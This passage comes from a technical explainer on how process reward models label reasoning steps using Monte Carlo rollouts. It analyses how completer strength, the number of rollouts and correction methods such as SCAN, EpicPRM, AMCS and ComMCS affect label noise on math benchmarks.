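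The case for treating a step value as a forecast is even stronger outside mathematics. An action such as opening a web page is usually neither true nor false, so there may be no correctness label to prefer. *AgentPRM* (2025), which studies language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, bases its rewards on the policy's expected success after each action and on the progress between actions. Setlur and colleagues measure progress under a different policy from the one they want to improve, and choose it partly for how well it distinguishes between the steps of the policy being improved.

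### BiRM

If checking calls for correctness and searching calls for a forecast, a model could predict both. Chen, He and colleagues (2025), in *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals*, built such a model and called it BiRM. It has one output for the correctness of each step and another for the chance that the partial solution will succeed. The correctness labels came from another language model, DeepSeek-V3, which judged the steps. The value labels came from eight rollouts per step. To rank partial solutions, the team added the two predictions:

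$$f(s) = g(s) + \beta\, h(s)$$

Here $g$ combines the correctness scores of the steps so far, $h$ is the predicted value and $\beta$ sets the weight of $h$. The idea comes from A\*, a path-finding algorithm that adds the length of the route so far to an estimate of the length remaining. The analogy is loose because A\* adds two lengths in the same units, whereas here an early mistake can lower both $g$ and $h$ and so count twice.

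The team compared BiRM with a PRM for correctness alone and with one trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels. These are the average best-of-N accuracies over three test sets (GSM8K, a 500-problem MATH sample and Gaokao2023) and three values of N (128, 256 and 512):

| Base model | Correctness only (%) | Math-Shepherd (%) | BiRM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.9 | 59.0 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.3 | 66.3 | 68.3 |
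| Llama3.1-8B | 51.5 | 51.3 | 54.1 |

The two single-purpose PRMs perform about equally well, and BiRM beats the better one by 1.1 to 2.6 points. Some individual gains are larger. With Qwen2.5-7B and 512 candidates, BiRM reached 50.4% on Gaokao2023, versus 47.3% for the correctness PRM. In a beam search, which scores partial solutions and keeps only the highest-scoring ones, BiRM with Llama3.1-8B reached 46.1% on the MATH sample, while the correctness PRM reached 42.3% and an outcome reward model reached 41.1%.

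Much of the best-of-N gain did not require rollouts at each step. In one variant, Chen and colleagues used the correctness of each solution's final answer as the value label for all its steps. With Qwen2.5-7B and 512 candidates, this variant scored 61.1% on the MATH sample, against 58.4% for the correctness PRM and 63.4% for BiRM with soft labels from eight rollouts. This makes sense if values belong to policies, because a finished solution is one rollout from each of its prefixes, completed by the same model that wrote the prefix.

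The search result is better evidence for forecasting than the best-of-N results, because best-of-N ranks finished solutions, and predicting the value of a finished solution amounts to predicting whether its answer is right. The experimental setup also favoured the forecast, since each verifier started from the generator whose solutions it would score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier should ideally work on other models' reasoning too.

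## What strong and weak completers do to the labels

Stronger completers reduce under-estimation of step values but can increase over-estimation, so anyone who uses rollout labels to find mistakes needs to know how large each effect is.

### How the first bad label moves

The more correct steps a completer has to label, the more likely it is to give at least one of them a bad label, an error called under-estimation. Suppose a completer has a 30% chance of reaching the answer from each of six correct steps. All eight rollouts from a step fail with probability $0.7^8$, or about 6%, so there is a 30% chance that at least one of the six steps gets a bad label. If the completer's chance of success is 10%, that rises to 97%. An early bad label is especially harmful when PRM builders discard everything after it, as Zhang and colleagues did, because they lose the later correct steps too.

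Over-estimation happens when the completer repairs a mistake. *Athena* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which two perfect squares differ by 133 and the task is to find their smallest possible sum. The partial solution correctly writes the difference as $(x+y)(x-y) = 133$, then claims that 133 is 13 times 10. A weak completer continues from this error, gets fractions for $x$ and $y$, and ends with a wrong answer. A strong completer recognises that $x$ and $y$ must be whole numbers, goes back to the factors of 133, finds 19 times 7, and reaches the correct answer, 205. This success is enough to give the incorrect step a good hard label, whereas the weak completer's failure counts towards the bad label it should have.

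A mistake usually gets harder to repair as more steps build on it, so the bad label often comes late. Suppose a completer recovers from an incorrect step 40% of the time, and this rate halves with each further step. With eight rollouts per step, the chance that the first bad label falls on the incorrect step is under 2%. It is most likely to fall two (35%) or three (31%) steps later.

The label on the final answer doesn't depend on the completer, which limits these errors. If the answer is wrong, the first bad label comes by the last step. But an earlier mistake in a solution that reaches the right answer may never get a bad label. The only possible error in a fully correct solution is under-estimation, since there is no mistake to detect late.

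One completer can make both kinds of error on different problems. Ding and colleagues note that a very capable model may recover from any mistake on a simple problem, so every step looks good. A model that is too weak for an olympiad problem may fail from every prefix, so every step looks bad. Neither set of labels helps locate a mistake, and they conclude that the completer's ability should match the problem's difficulty.

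### Larger completers on grade-school problems

In an early comparison of completers, reported in 2023, the Math-Shepherd team labelled 160 steps from solutions to GSM8K training problems by hand and had several completers label the same steps. With four rollouts per step, hard labels from a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA2 model were 85.0% accurate, and those from the 70-billion-parameter version were 86% accurate. Methods that compare each step with reference solutions reached at most 75.6%.

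The two completers differ in accuracy by one or two steps out of 160. Sampling error on each figure is about ±5 percentage points, so the gap is almost no evidence about the effect of completer size. The better evidence for larger completers is that their labels had lower cross-entropy loss against the human labels. This loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

The team also tested whether it matters if the completer already knows the problems. They fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter model on three datasets: the GSM8K training set, the same set without the questions used in the test, and MetaMATH, an augmented version of the training set. The model that had not seen the test questions had a markedly higher loss than the other two. At most 160 questions out of several thousand were removed, so the model's unfamiliarity with them probably mattered more than having less training data.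 The team concluded that completers should learn the questions in advance.

That advice makes sense if under-estimation is the main problem. A completer that remembers a problem is less likely to fail after a correct step, but it may also reach the remembered answer after a wrong step, which would make over-estimation worse. The lower loss suggests that the first effect was larger on these steps. The 85% and 86% figures may also be too optimistic for new problems, because the team had trained both completers on MetaMATH, which covers the GSM8K training questions.

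### Early and late errors by self-confidence

For *SCAN*, Ding and colleagues ran a larger study on the 3,400 human-annotated solutions in ProcessBench. They used four completers, all trained to follow instructions: Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5-Math models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Each completer produced eight rollouts per step, and the team compared the first step from which all eight failed with the first error marked by humans. Each completer also attempted every problem 16 times from the start. The share of correct attempts, called the completer's self-confidence on that problem, measures how easy the problem is for that model.

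The early errors were concentrated on problems where the completer had low self-confidence. Under-estimation would produce this pattern, since a model that rarely solves a problem from the start will often fail even after several correct steps.

For the more capable Qwen model, the late errors were concentrated on problems where it had high self-confidence, while for Llama they were spread more evenly. Ding and colleagues attribute the Qwen pattern to its stronger ability to correct errors. Part of the pattern may arise simply because Qwen reliably solves more of the problems, so more of its labels of every kind come from high-confidence problems.

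Labels were still cleaner overall when self-confidence was high. On problems that a completer solved at least 75% of the time, its labels more often identified the right step. When it detected an error but misplaced it, the label was usually slightly too late. These results support only part of the advice to match the completer to the problem. They show clearly that a completer shouldn't label problems it can hardly solve, but they give less reason to avoid problems it solves easily.

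Using a model much better at math as the completer made the labels only slightly less noisy. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved 83.6% of MATH problems when it wrote one solution to each, compared with 51.5% for Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. Yet by Ding and colleagues' measure, 51.8% of Qwen's labels on ProcessBench were noisy, compared with 56.2% of Llama's. One would expect such a small difference if the stronger model made fewer early errors but more late ones.

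These noise rates look far worse than the 86% accuracy on the GSM8K steps, but that figure is for individual steps. Ding and colleagues checked whether the labels found the first error in a whole solution, so one wrong label at or before that error makes the result wrong. If each label were independently right 86% of the time, all six labels in a six-step solution would be right only 40% of the time.

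The PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on their own rollout labels accepted 91.2% of correct solutions on GSM8K but rejected most of the correct ones on OlympiadBench, which suggests that under-estimation grows with difficulty. However, a PRM that they trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels accepted 93.8% of correct solutions on OlympiadBench and located only 7.4% of the errors. Math-Shepherd's completer had learned from versions of the problems it was labelling, which might have made it too likely to succeed after wrong steps. The two data sets also differ in their problems and generators, so the cause of the difference between the PRMs is uncertain.

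### Seven completers on competition problems

In January 2026, Xie and colleagues compared seven completers from the Qwen2.5 family, four specialised for mathematics and three general. Each produced hard labels for steps in a subset of the PRM800K test data, and the team compared these labels with the human ones. They call the models "generators" in their table, although the models only completed existing solutions.

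The F1 in this experiment differs from the one used for ProcessBench. It is the harmonic mean of precision (of the steps a labeller puts in a class, the share that belong there) and recall (of the steps that belong in the class, the share the labeller puts there). Its meaning therefore depends on whether the class is correct steps or wrong steps. The paper doesn't specify which, but its wording suggests correct steps, because it calls a wrong step with a good label a false positive.

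The numbers point to wrong steps. Let $e$ be the share of labels that are wrong, which is 1 minus the accuracy, and let TP be the share of all steps that belong to the class and get the right label. Then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,\mathrm{TP}}{2\,\mathrm{TP} + e}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{TP} = \frac{e\,F_1}{2\,(1 - F_1)}$$

Xie and colleagues also report results after a judge model discards successful rollouts that explicitly corrected the step being labelled. Discarding successes can change labels only from good to bad, so it can't increase the number of correct steps labelled good. But TP for the general 7B model rises from 21% of all steps to 35% after filtering, and it rises for the other six completers too. If the team filtered the same rollouts it had used for the original labels, TP must count wrong steps labelled bad.

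Subtracting TP from the accuracy gives the share of steps that are correct and labelled good. The last two columns of this table come from that calculation, and both are percentages of all steps.

| Completer | Accuracy | F1 | Wrong steps labelled bad (%) | Correct steps labelled good (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-1.5B | 0.655 | 0.698 | 40 | 26 |
| Math-1.5B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.650 | 31 | 35 |
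| Math-7B | 0.646 | 0.674 | 37 | 28 |
| Math-7B-Instruct | 0.665 | 0.671 | 34 | 32 |
| General 7B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.521 | 21 | 40 |
| General 14B-Instruct | 0.610 | 0.551 | 24 | 37 |
| General 32B-Instruct | 0.631 | 0.549 | 22 | 41 |

The accuracies are all within 5.5 points of each other, but the completers make different mistakes. The smallest model, Math-1.5B, catches nearly twice as many wrong steps as the general 32B model but also rejects many more correct ones. In Ding and colleagues' terms, Math-1.5B is more prone to under-estimation and the general models to over-estimation.

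The F1 scores are a poor guide to which completer is best. The figures imply that between 45% and 59% of the steps in the test were wrong. Labelling every step bad would therefore give an F1 of at least 0.62, higher than any of the three general models scored. Math-1.5B leads on F1 partly because it labels so many steps bad.

Model size makes little difference within each group. Going from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters lowers the F1 of the base mathematics models and raises that of the instruction-trained ones, but accuracy barely changes in either case. Among the general models, the 32B model is 2.1 points more accurate than the 7B model. The difference between mathematics models and general models is larger and more consistent.

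The mathematics model passes fewer wrong steps than the general 14B model, which is hard to explain by mathematical ability alone. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves about 84% of MATH problems with one solution each, and Xie and colleagues report 78% for the general model, though the two figures come from different evaluations. If greater ability always led a model to repair more mistakes, the mathematics model would pass more wrong steps. Perhaps general models are more likely to correct the text they are given, while mathematics models have learned to continue a worked solution as written. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would mean that the labels depend on how a completer treats earlier steps as well as on its ability.

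### Why size helped in 2023 but not in 2026

PRM800K contains competition problems, which are harder than the grade-school problems in GSM8K. This difference can explain why accuracy is lower on PRM800K, but not why completer size matters less there. A weak completer fails more often after correct steps when the problems are hard, so size should matter more on PRM800K.

The later completers were also much better at mathematics. LLaMA2-70B, fine-tuned on MetaMATH, solved 80.4% of GSM8K problems, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solved about the same share of MATH problems. GSM8K was therefore about as difficult for the LLaMA2 model as MATH was for the Qwen model.

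Self-correction is a better explanation. When Xie and colleagues discarded rollouts that explicitly corrected the step, the labels improved for all seven completers. F1 rose most for the three general models, which had most often passed wrong steps before filtering. If a larger model fails less often after correct steps but repairs more wrong ones, the two effects can cancel out.

Specialised training also matters, because it can change how a completer behaves without changing its size. The LLaMA2 completers in the 2023 size comparison were all fine-tuned on MetaMATH, so size varied while the fine-tuning data stayed fixed. The Qwen comparison varies both size and kind of training, but even among completers with the same kind of training, size has little effect on accuracy.

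The mix of correct and wrong steps in the test may matter just as much. If exactly half the steps in Xie and colleagues' test were wrong, which fits the range above, Math-1.5B correctly labelled 80% of wrong steps and 51% of correct ones, while the general 32B model correctly labelled 45% and 81%. With the same error rates on a set in which only 15% of steps were wrong, Math-1.5B's accuracy would drop from 65.5% to about 56% and the 32B model's would rise from 63.1% to about 76%, reversing their ranking. If most of the 160 GSM8K steps were correct, this effect could account for much of the advantage of larger completers in 2023.

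It could also help explain why the stronger completer did better in another test on PRM800K. The Athena team sampled 50 problems and took eight rollouts per step. Hard labels from Mistral-7B-Instruct were 78.2% accurate, compared with 83.4% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. Both figures are well above those of Xie and colleagues. The Athena team notes that PRM800K has more correct steps than wrong ones, and a completer that passes most steps would score well on a sample with that imbalance. If 15% of the steps were wrong, labelling every step correct would give 85% accuracy, higher than either completer.

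The stronger completer was far from always right when the two disagreed. Where their labels agreed, 94.1% were correct. When two hard labels disagree, exactly one is right, so if $q$ is the share of steps on which they agreed,

$$0.782 + 0.834 = 2 \times 0.941\,q + (1 - q)$$

This gives $q \approx 0.70$, so the completers disagreed on about 30% of steps. On those steps, the 72-billion-parameter model was right 59% of the time and the 7-billion-parameter model 41%. Replacing the weaker completer with the stronger one would therefore fix many labels but break almost as many others. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this, so comparisons of completers should report error rates on correct and wrong steps separately.

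### Completers that reason at length

All the completers in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier. Developers have since trained models to reason at length before answering, and these models often check and revise their own work. No published study seems to have measured how accurate step labels are when such a model is the completer. The mechanisms above suggest fewer early errors and more late ones, but the size of the change is unknown.

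The closest evidence comes from research on self-correction. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025) started a model's own reasoning with a wrong step and had the model continue. Every model tested this way did worse except Qwen3-235B-A22B, which was unaffected, so long reasoning does not guarantee that a model will recover.

A model that is unaffected by wrong steps would be a poor completer for finding them. If it succeeds 90% of the time both from the start of a problem and after a wrong first step, the soft label for that step will be about 0.9, which does not indicate that the step is wrong.

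Where a labeller puts the prefix could also change the result. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* warns that if the wrong step appears in the user's message, the model may treat it as part of the question or as a distraction. Putting the step inside the model's reasoning avoids this, but commercial interfaces to closed models generally don't allow it. Labels from closed and open models might therefore differ partly because the prefix was in a different place.

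*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) introduces errors into solution openings written by one model and has every model under test complete the same altered openings. It also measures how often each model solves the problems unaided. Researchers could adapt this design by adding unaltered openings and taking several rollouts from each opening, to measure how often a long-reasoning model fails after correct steps and how often it recovers from wrong ones.

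## How many rollouts a label needs

A label made from eight rollouts can be misleading because of sampling error or bias. Sampling error occurs when the rollouts happen to go unusually well or badly. Bias occurs when the completer succeeds too often or too rarely for its success rate to show whether the step is correct. More rollouts reduce sampling error but not bias, and with hard labels they can make over-estimation worse.

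### Sampling error in a soft label

Write $p$ for the step value $V^{\mu}(s)$. A rollout counts as 1 with probability $p$ and as 0 otherwise, so its variance is $p(1-p)$. The number of successes in $N$ independent rollouts has $N$ times that variance. Dividing the number by $N$ to get the soft label divides the variance by $N^2$, which leaves $p(1-p)/N$. The square root is the standard error, the typical distance between the soft label and the step value:

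$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.18 with eight rollouts. With that many rollouts, a step with an even chance of success gets a label of 0.25 or lower, or 0.75 or higher, 29% of the time. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 takes 100 rollouts.

Measuring a change in value between two steps takes even more rollouts. Suppose the value drops from 0.6 to 0.5. With eight rollouts from each prefix, the standard error of the difference is 0.25, much larger than the drop. The drop equals two standard errors only at about 200 rollouts per prefix.

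Bias appears when we compare the soft label with the step's correctness $c$, which is 1 for a right step and 0 for a wrong one. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{y}^{\text{soft}} - c)^2\right] = \frac{p(1-p)}{N} + (p - c)^2$$

Only the sampling term contains $N$. In the invented example near the start, the weak completer succeeds 10% of the time after a right step. With eight rollouts, sampling adds 0.01 to the squared error and bias adds 0.81, so even 800 rollouts would barely reduce the total. The strong completer succeeds 40% of the time after a wrong step, and with eight rollouts sampling adds 0.03 and bias adds 0.16. If the goal is only to estimate the completer's value, $p$ replaces $c$ and the bias is zero.

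Training also averages out some of the sampling error in soft labels, because labels that are too high by chance tend to offset labels on similar steps that are too low. It doesn't average out bias that shifts the labels of similar steps in the same direction.

### The hidden threshold in a hard label

Setting the chance that a hard label is 1, $1-(1-p)^N$, to one half gives the step value above which a good label is more likely than a bad one:

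$$p_{1/2} = 1 - 2^{-1/N} \approx \frac{0.69}{N}$$

The last two columns of this table apply the formula to the two completers in the example.

| N | Standard error of the soft label at p = 0.5 | Value at which a good hard label is as likely as a bad one | Weak completer labels the right step good | Strong completer labels the wrong step good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10% | 40% |
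| 4 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 34% | 87% |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 57% | 98% |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 81% | over 99.9% |
| 64 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

The number of rollouts therefore acts as a hidden threshold. Going from 4 rollouts to 64 lowers that threshold from 0.16 to 0.01, which changes what the label measures, though a team may think it has only made the measurement more precise. With 64 rollouts, the weak completer almost never mislabels the right step. The strong completer often mislabels the wrong step at all of these settings, and does so more often as the number of rollouts grows.

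If a completer guesses the right answer once in a hundred attempts after a wrong step, that step has a 47% chance of getting a good label with 64 rollouts.

On the policy-relative view, $1-(1-p)^N$ is the value of a different policy that makes $N$ attempts and succeeds if any of them does. Raising $N$ is like switching to a stronger completer, so it reduces under-estimation and increases over-estimation. Requiring a fixed fraction of the rollouts to succeed, such as a quarter, avoids this effect. As rollouts are added, the label settles at 1 if $p$ is above that fraction and at 0 if it is below.

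### When more rollouts made labels worse

Math-Shepherd reports this trade-off on its 160 hand-labelled GSM8K steps. The 70-billion-parameter completer reached 86% accuracy at four rollouts, but its accuracy fell with more rollouts. The paper attributes the fall to wrong steps that received good labels.

A simple model reproduces the rise and fall. Let $\rho$ be the share of steps that are correct, $p_+$ the completer's success rate after a correct step and $p_-$ its success rate after a wrong one. Then

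$$\text{accuracy}(N) = \rho\left[1-(1-p_+)^N\right] + (1-\rho)(1-p_-)^N$$

Suppose half the steps are correct, with $p_+ = 0.6$ and $p_- = 0.1$. Label accuracy is 75% with one rollout, peaks at 83% with three, and falls to 71% with eight and 59% with sixteen. If 85% of the steps are correct, accuracy peaks at five rollouts instead. The best number of rollouts therefore depends on the completer and on the share of steps that are correct, so the Math-Shepherd result doesn't show that four is a good choice in general.

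The eight rollouts per step in the team's own training set were not necessarily a mistake, because LLemma-7B completed those solutions and a weaker completer usually needs more rollouts before accuracy peaks.

The cross-entropy loss between soft labels and human labels kept falling as N grew. Part of this improvement comes from the measure itself. Cross-entropy penalizes a label of exactly 0 on a correct step much more than a label of 1/8, so replacing zeros with small fractions lowers the loss a lot. Even with unlimited rollouts, the loss on a correct step settles at $-\ln p$ rather than zero. For the weak completer's correct step, that is 2.3. The team's PRMs performed about equally well with either kind of label.

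More recent evidence also suggests that sampling error isn't the main problem. Xie and colleagues compared rollout labels with human labels at several sampling budgets and found significant differences at every budget, as we would expect if bias accounts for most of the disagreement.

### One success in sixteen

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models*, studied how far to trust a good label that rests on only a few successes. Their data set, VisualPRM400K-v1.1, is for training PRMs to score reasoning about images. It has 565,096 solutions with about 3.17 million steps. Each step has 16 rollouts, which makes about 51 million rollouts. 3.57% of steps get a bad hard label.

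The team assumes that step values across the data follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, $a$ and $b$. After $k$ successes in $N$ rollouts, the distribution for that step's value becomes $\mathrm{Beta}(a+k,\ b+N-k)$. The chance that the value is below some minimum $\tau$ is then

$$\eta(k) = \Pr(p < \tau \mid k) = I_{\tau}(a+k,\ b+N-k)$$

where $I_\tau$ is the area under the beta curve from 0 to $\tau$. To see what this implies, suppose every value is equally likely beforehand ($a = b = 1$) and $\tau$ is 0.25. One success in 16 leaves a 95% chance that the value is below 0.25. Four successes leave a 43% chance, and eight leave about 1%. A hard label treats all three results the same.

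Li and colleagues call a "good" label a pseudo-positive when the step's value is below $\tau$. But a low value doesn't show that the step is wrong. One success in 16 could mean that the completer repaired a mistake, or that the step is correct and the rest of the problem is hard. More rollouts would confirm that the value is low but wouldn't show which explanation is right. The team acknowledges that a stricter cut-off can label correct steps on hard problems as bad.

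The team also tested which solutions are worth training on. It gave each solution a score that combines the mix of its labels with the reliability of the good ones:

$$\mathrm{BIS} = \left[g(1-g) + \alpha\right] R$$

Here $g$ is the share of steps labelled good, $R$ is the average soft label of those steps and $\alpha$ is a constant set to 0.05. Solutions score well if they contain both good and bad labels and many rollouts from the good steps succeed. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on the top-scoring 10% of solutions gave an F1 of 65.5 on a human-annotated test of visual reasoning, compared with 65.1 for the full data. With a second base model, the top 10% scored 0.9 points below the full data and the top 25% matched it.

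This saves training time but no rollouts, because the score can be computed only after labelling. A team could instead choose a random quarter of the data before labelling. Training on a random quarter gave results 1.8 points below the full data with the first model and 1.1 points below with the second. Labelling three quarters less data may be worth that loss.

### What the rollouts cost

Labeling a 10-step solution with N = 8 rollouts per step takes 80 rollouts. They are shorter than full solutions, because a rollout from step seven has to write only the last three steps. If every rollout also reaches its answer at step ten, the 80 rollouts contain 360 steps, the same number as in 36 full solutions. The eight rollouts for the last step are unnecessary, because that step already gives the answer.

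Hard labels allow an easy saving, because the first success settles the label. Running rollouts one at a time and stopping at the first success takes, on average,

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

rollouts. With a limit of eight, this is 1.1 for a step value of 0.9 and 5.7 for a value of 0.1. A step from which the completer never succeeds still takes all eight. Stopping early gives up the soft label, and it may not save much time on hardware that runs many rollouts at once.

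### Binary search and the assumption behind it

In 2024, Luo and colleagues introduced OmegaPRM, which uses binary search to find the first bad step in a wrong solution. Each check halves the part of the solution that could contain that step, so a 10-step solution needs at most four checks, or 32 rollouts at N = 8. The method then labels every step before the first bad one as correct and every later step as incorrect (*An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*).

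The search works reliably only if the labels switch from good to bad once and never switch back. Correctness can be defined to behave this way, but step values don't have to. Suppose the first mistake in an eight-step solution is at step seven. Step four is correct but leaves the hardest part of the problem unsolved, so a weak completer fails from there. The generator then solves the hard part in step five, and the completer succeeds from steps five and six. A search that starts at step five looks later and finds the real mistake, but one that starts at step four looks earlier, settles on step four as the first bad step, and mislabels steps four through six.

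Checking the steps in order would also stop at step four. Binary search can be less likely to stop too early, because it checks fewer correct steps. Suppose the first mistake in a 10-step solution is at step six, and each earlier step has a 6% chance of being wrongly labeled bad, as it does when the completer succeeds 30% of the time. Checking in order tests five correct steps, with a 26% chance that at least one is labeled bad. A binary search that starts at step five tests only that one correct step, so its risk is 6%, if the completer never recovers from the mistake.

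The EpicPRM paper describes OmegaPRM's search and measures the saving on 800 wrong solutions. It also tests an adaptive version that varies the starting point and the number of rollouts. The number of tokens, the word fragments that language models write, is a good measure of the computation used.

| Search | Steps checked | Rollouts | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order, 48 rollouts per step | 4,204 | 209,810 | 76.7 million |
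| Binary, 48 rollouts per step | 2,620 | 133,780 | 42.5 million |
| Adaptive binary, 16 to 72 rollouts per step | 2,539 | 70,400 | 27.3 million |

Binary search alone generated 44.54% fewer tokens than checking steps in order, and the adaptive version generated 64.39% fewer. Most of the additional saving came from taking fewer rollouts per step, since the new starting point reduced the number of steps checked by only 3%.

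The 64% also depends on a high baseline of 48 rollouts per step. The adaptive search used 88 rollouts per solution, and solutions in the data set averaged about 10 steps. Labelling every step with eight rollouts, as Math-Shepherd does, would take about 80. EpicPRM therefore gives more precise estimates than Math-Shepherd for roughly the same number of rollouts.

The search starts earlier in a solution when the problem is harder, meaning the completers solve it from scratch less often. The team chose this because, in 22,000 wrong solutions, first errors came earlier on harder problems. If the team located those errors with rollouts, which seems likely given the number of solutions, underestimated step values on hard problems could explain part of the pattern.

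### Spending rollouts where they are needed

EpicPRM chooses N separately for each problem. It starts with 16 rollouts from the beginning of the problem and adds more until over 10 have succeeded. This controls the error relative to the size of the value:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}}$$

Since $Np$ is the expected number of successes, 10 successes keep the relative error below about 32%. Relative error matters for EpicPRM because it evaluates a step by comparing the success rate after it with the success rate from the start. Getting 10 successes takes about 20 rollouts on a problem that the completers solve half the time, and about 67 on one that they solve 15% of the time.

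*From Static to Dynamic* instead adapts N to each step, using a method called AMCS. AMCS starts with six rollouts, estimates how uncertain the result is, and runs more until the uncertainty is low enough or it reaches a limit of 32. Steps with estimated values between 0.4 and 0.6 received 20 rollouts on average, while those below 0.2 or above 0.8 received about seven.

This is close to the ideal allocation for soft labels. Twenty rollouts at a value of 0.5 and seven at 0.1 both give a standard error of about 0.11. The method uses fewer rollouts than a fixed 16 per step unless more than about two thirds of the steps need 20. It doesn't save rollouts compared with a fixed seven per step, but it estimates the middle values more accurately.

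The same allocation is wasteful for hard labels. Eight rollouts from a step with a value of 0.5 include at least one success 99.6% of the time, so further rollouts hardly ever change the label. Labels are less certain for steps with low values, where AMCS tends to stop early. A step with a value of 0.3 has a 12% chance that its first six rollouts all fail. If sampling stops there, the step gets a soft label of 0 that further rollouts would probably have corrected.

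AMCS also sorts the rollouts into three clusters by length and the model's confidence. It estimates a success rate for each cluster, then averages these rates, weighting each by the number of rollouts in the cluster. This average equals the total number of successes divided by the total number of rollouts. The clusters therefore affect when sampling stops, but not the label calculated from a given set of rollouts.

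### Getting more from the same rollouts

Another way to use fewer rollouts is to estimate the step value better from existing ones. EpicPRM weights each rollout by its log perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, because the team considers a plain count too dependent on luck. But likely continuations already appear more often in the sample, so a plain count reflects their probability. Weighting by log perplexity gives unlikely rollouts extra influence, which generally biases the estimate.

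Since no unbiased estimate from the same $N$ results can beat the plain fraction, Sun and colleagues bring in results from the next step. A step's value is the average value of the steps that the completer might write next, and the labelling procedure has already run rollouts from one of them. Their method, ComMCS, combines the two soft labels:

$$\hat{V}_{\text{new}}(s_n) = w\,\hat{V}(s_n) + (1-w)\,\hat{V}(s_{n+1})$$

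How much this helps depends on how widely the values of the possible next steps vary. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of those values, the formula in the paper for the variance of the next step's label, as an estimate of the current value, simplifies to

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N} + \left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)\sigma^2$$

With $p = 0.5$, $N = 8$ and the best possible weight $w$, borrowing the next step's rollouts is as good as having 16 rollouts if the next step never changes the value. If the next step always makes the value 0 or 1, its eight rollouts all give the same result and together count as one extra rollout. If the value has a standard deviation of 0.3 across possible next steps, the original eight rollouts and the eight borrowed ones are together worth about ten. Sun and colleagues also found this in a simulation.

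ComMCS requires the completer to have written the next step. If a different generator wrote it, the average value of the next step may differ from the completer's value at the current step, so the method reduces sampling error but adds bias. Math-Shepherd's data doesn't meet this requirement, because its solutions come from two generators and its rollouts from a separate completer. Selecting only solutions with wrong answers would also introduce bias, because their next steps are worse than average.

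The practical gains were modest. When PRMs picked from 32 candidate solutions to each problem in a 500-problem MATH sample, ComMCS raised accuracy from 23.6% to 25.8% with a DeepSeek base model, but accuracy stayed at 29.0% with a Qwen one. ComMCS normally sets $w$ separately for each step using the PRM's predictions, but a fixed weight of 0.9 on the current step also gave 25.8% with the DeepSeek model.

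## Correcting labels for the completer that made them

Because weak and strong completers bias labels in fairly predictable directions, researchers have tried to correct for the completer. Two of the main methods use only rollouts, and two others also use a language model to judge the steps. A successful correction would give a step the same label whichever completer produced the rollouts.

### Dividing by self-confidence

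In SCAN, Ding and colleagues divide the soft label by the completer's self-confidence on the problem, written SC here, and cap the result at 1:

$$\hat{y}^{\text{corr}}(s) = \min\left(\frac{\hat{y}^{\text{soft}}(s)}{\mathrm{SC}},\ 1\right)$$

This method compares the completer's success rate after the step with its success rate from the start. If a completer solves a problem 30% of the time from the start and still solves it 30% of the time after step two, its failures are not evidence that step two is wrong. The method assumes that a correct step never makes the problem harder for the completer. This is usually true, but not for steps that are correct but unhelpful.

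Suppose the strong completer in the earlier example solves the problem from the start 80% of the time, and the weak one 8%.

| Completer | Step | Step value | Value after division and cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Right | 0.9 | 1 |
| Strong | Wrong | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Weak | Right | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weak | Wrong | 0 | 0 |

The two completers' labels for the right step now match, so the under-estimation is gone. Their labels for the wrong step differ slightly more than before, because dividing by a number below 1 can only raise a label, so the division can't fix over-estimation. It would still help a PRM trained on an equal mix of the two sets of labels. The PRM's best scores would be 1 for the right step and 0.25 for the wrong one, instead of 0.5 and 0.2.

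The table uses exact step values, but real labels are estimated from a few rollouts. With eight rollouts, the weak completer fails every time after the right step in 43% of cases, and dividing by 0.08 leaves the label at zero. A single success gives a soft label of 0.125, which the division raises to the maximum of 1. The corrected label is then identical to the hard label, as it always is when self-confidence is at or below $1/N$.

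Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by running rollouts only on problems where the completer has high self-confidence. But the division changes little on those problems. At a self-confidence of 0.75, where their "high" range begins, it raises a label by at most a third. Leaving out the hard problems probably removes more under-estimation than the division does.

The division also can't reconcile two completers that rank prefixes differently, because it divides all of a completer's labels on a problem by the same number. The cap can create ties, but the order never reverses. The corrected labels also no longer predict how often the completer would succeed. The weak completer's corrected label for the right step is 1, yet a weak policy that continued from there would fail nine times out of ten.

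### Softer labels just before the first bad one

SCAN handles over-estimation separately. Since the first bad label tends to come slightly late, the labels just before it are the least reliable. Ding and colleagues use the corrected soft label for steps within a "tolerance distance" of the first step from which every rollout fails, and hard labels for earlier steps. They set this distance to 2.

Suppose a completer has a self-confidence of 0.8, and its soft labels for a six-step solution are 0.875, 0.75, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Hard labeling would mark the first five steps as good. SCAN labels the first three steps 1 and the rest 0.63, 0.31 and 0. If the mistake was really at step four, the PRM now trains on a lower label for that step, but SCAN would still label a mistake at step three as fully good.

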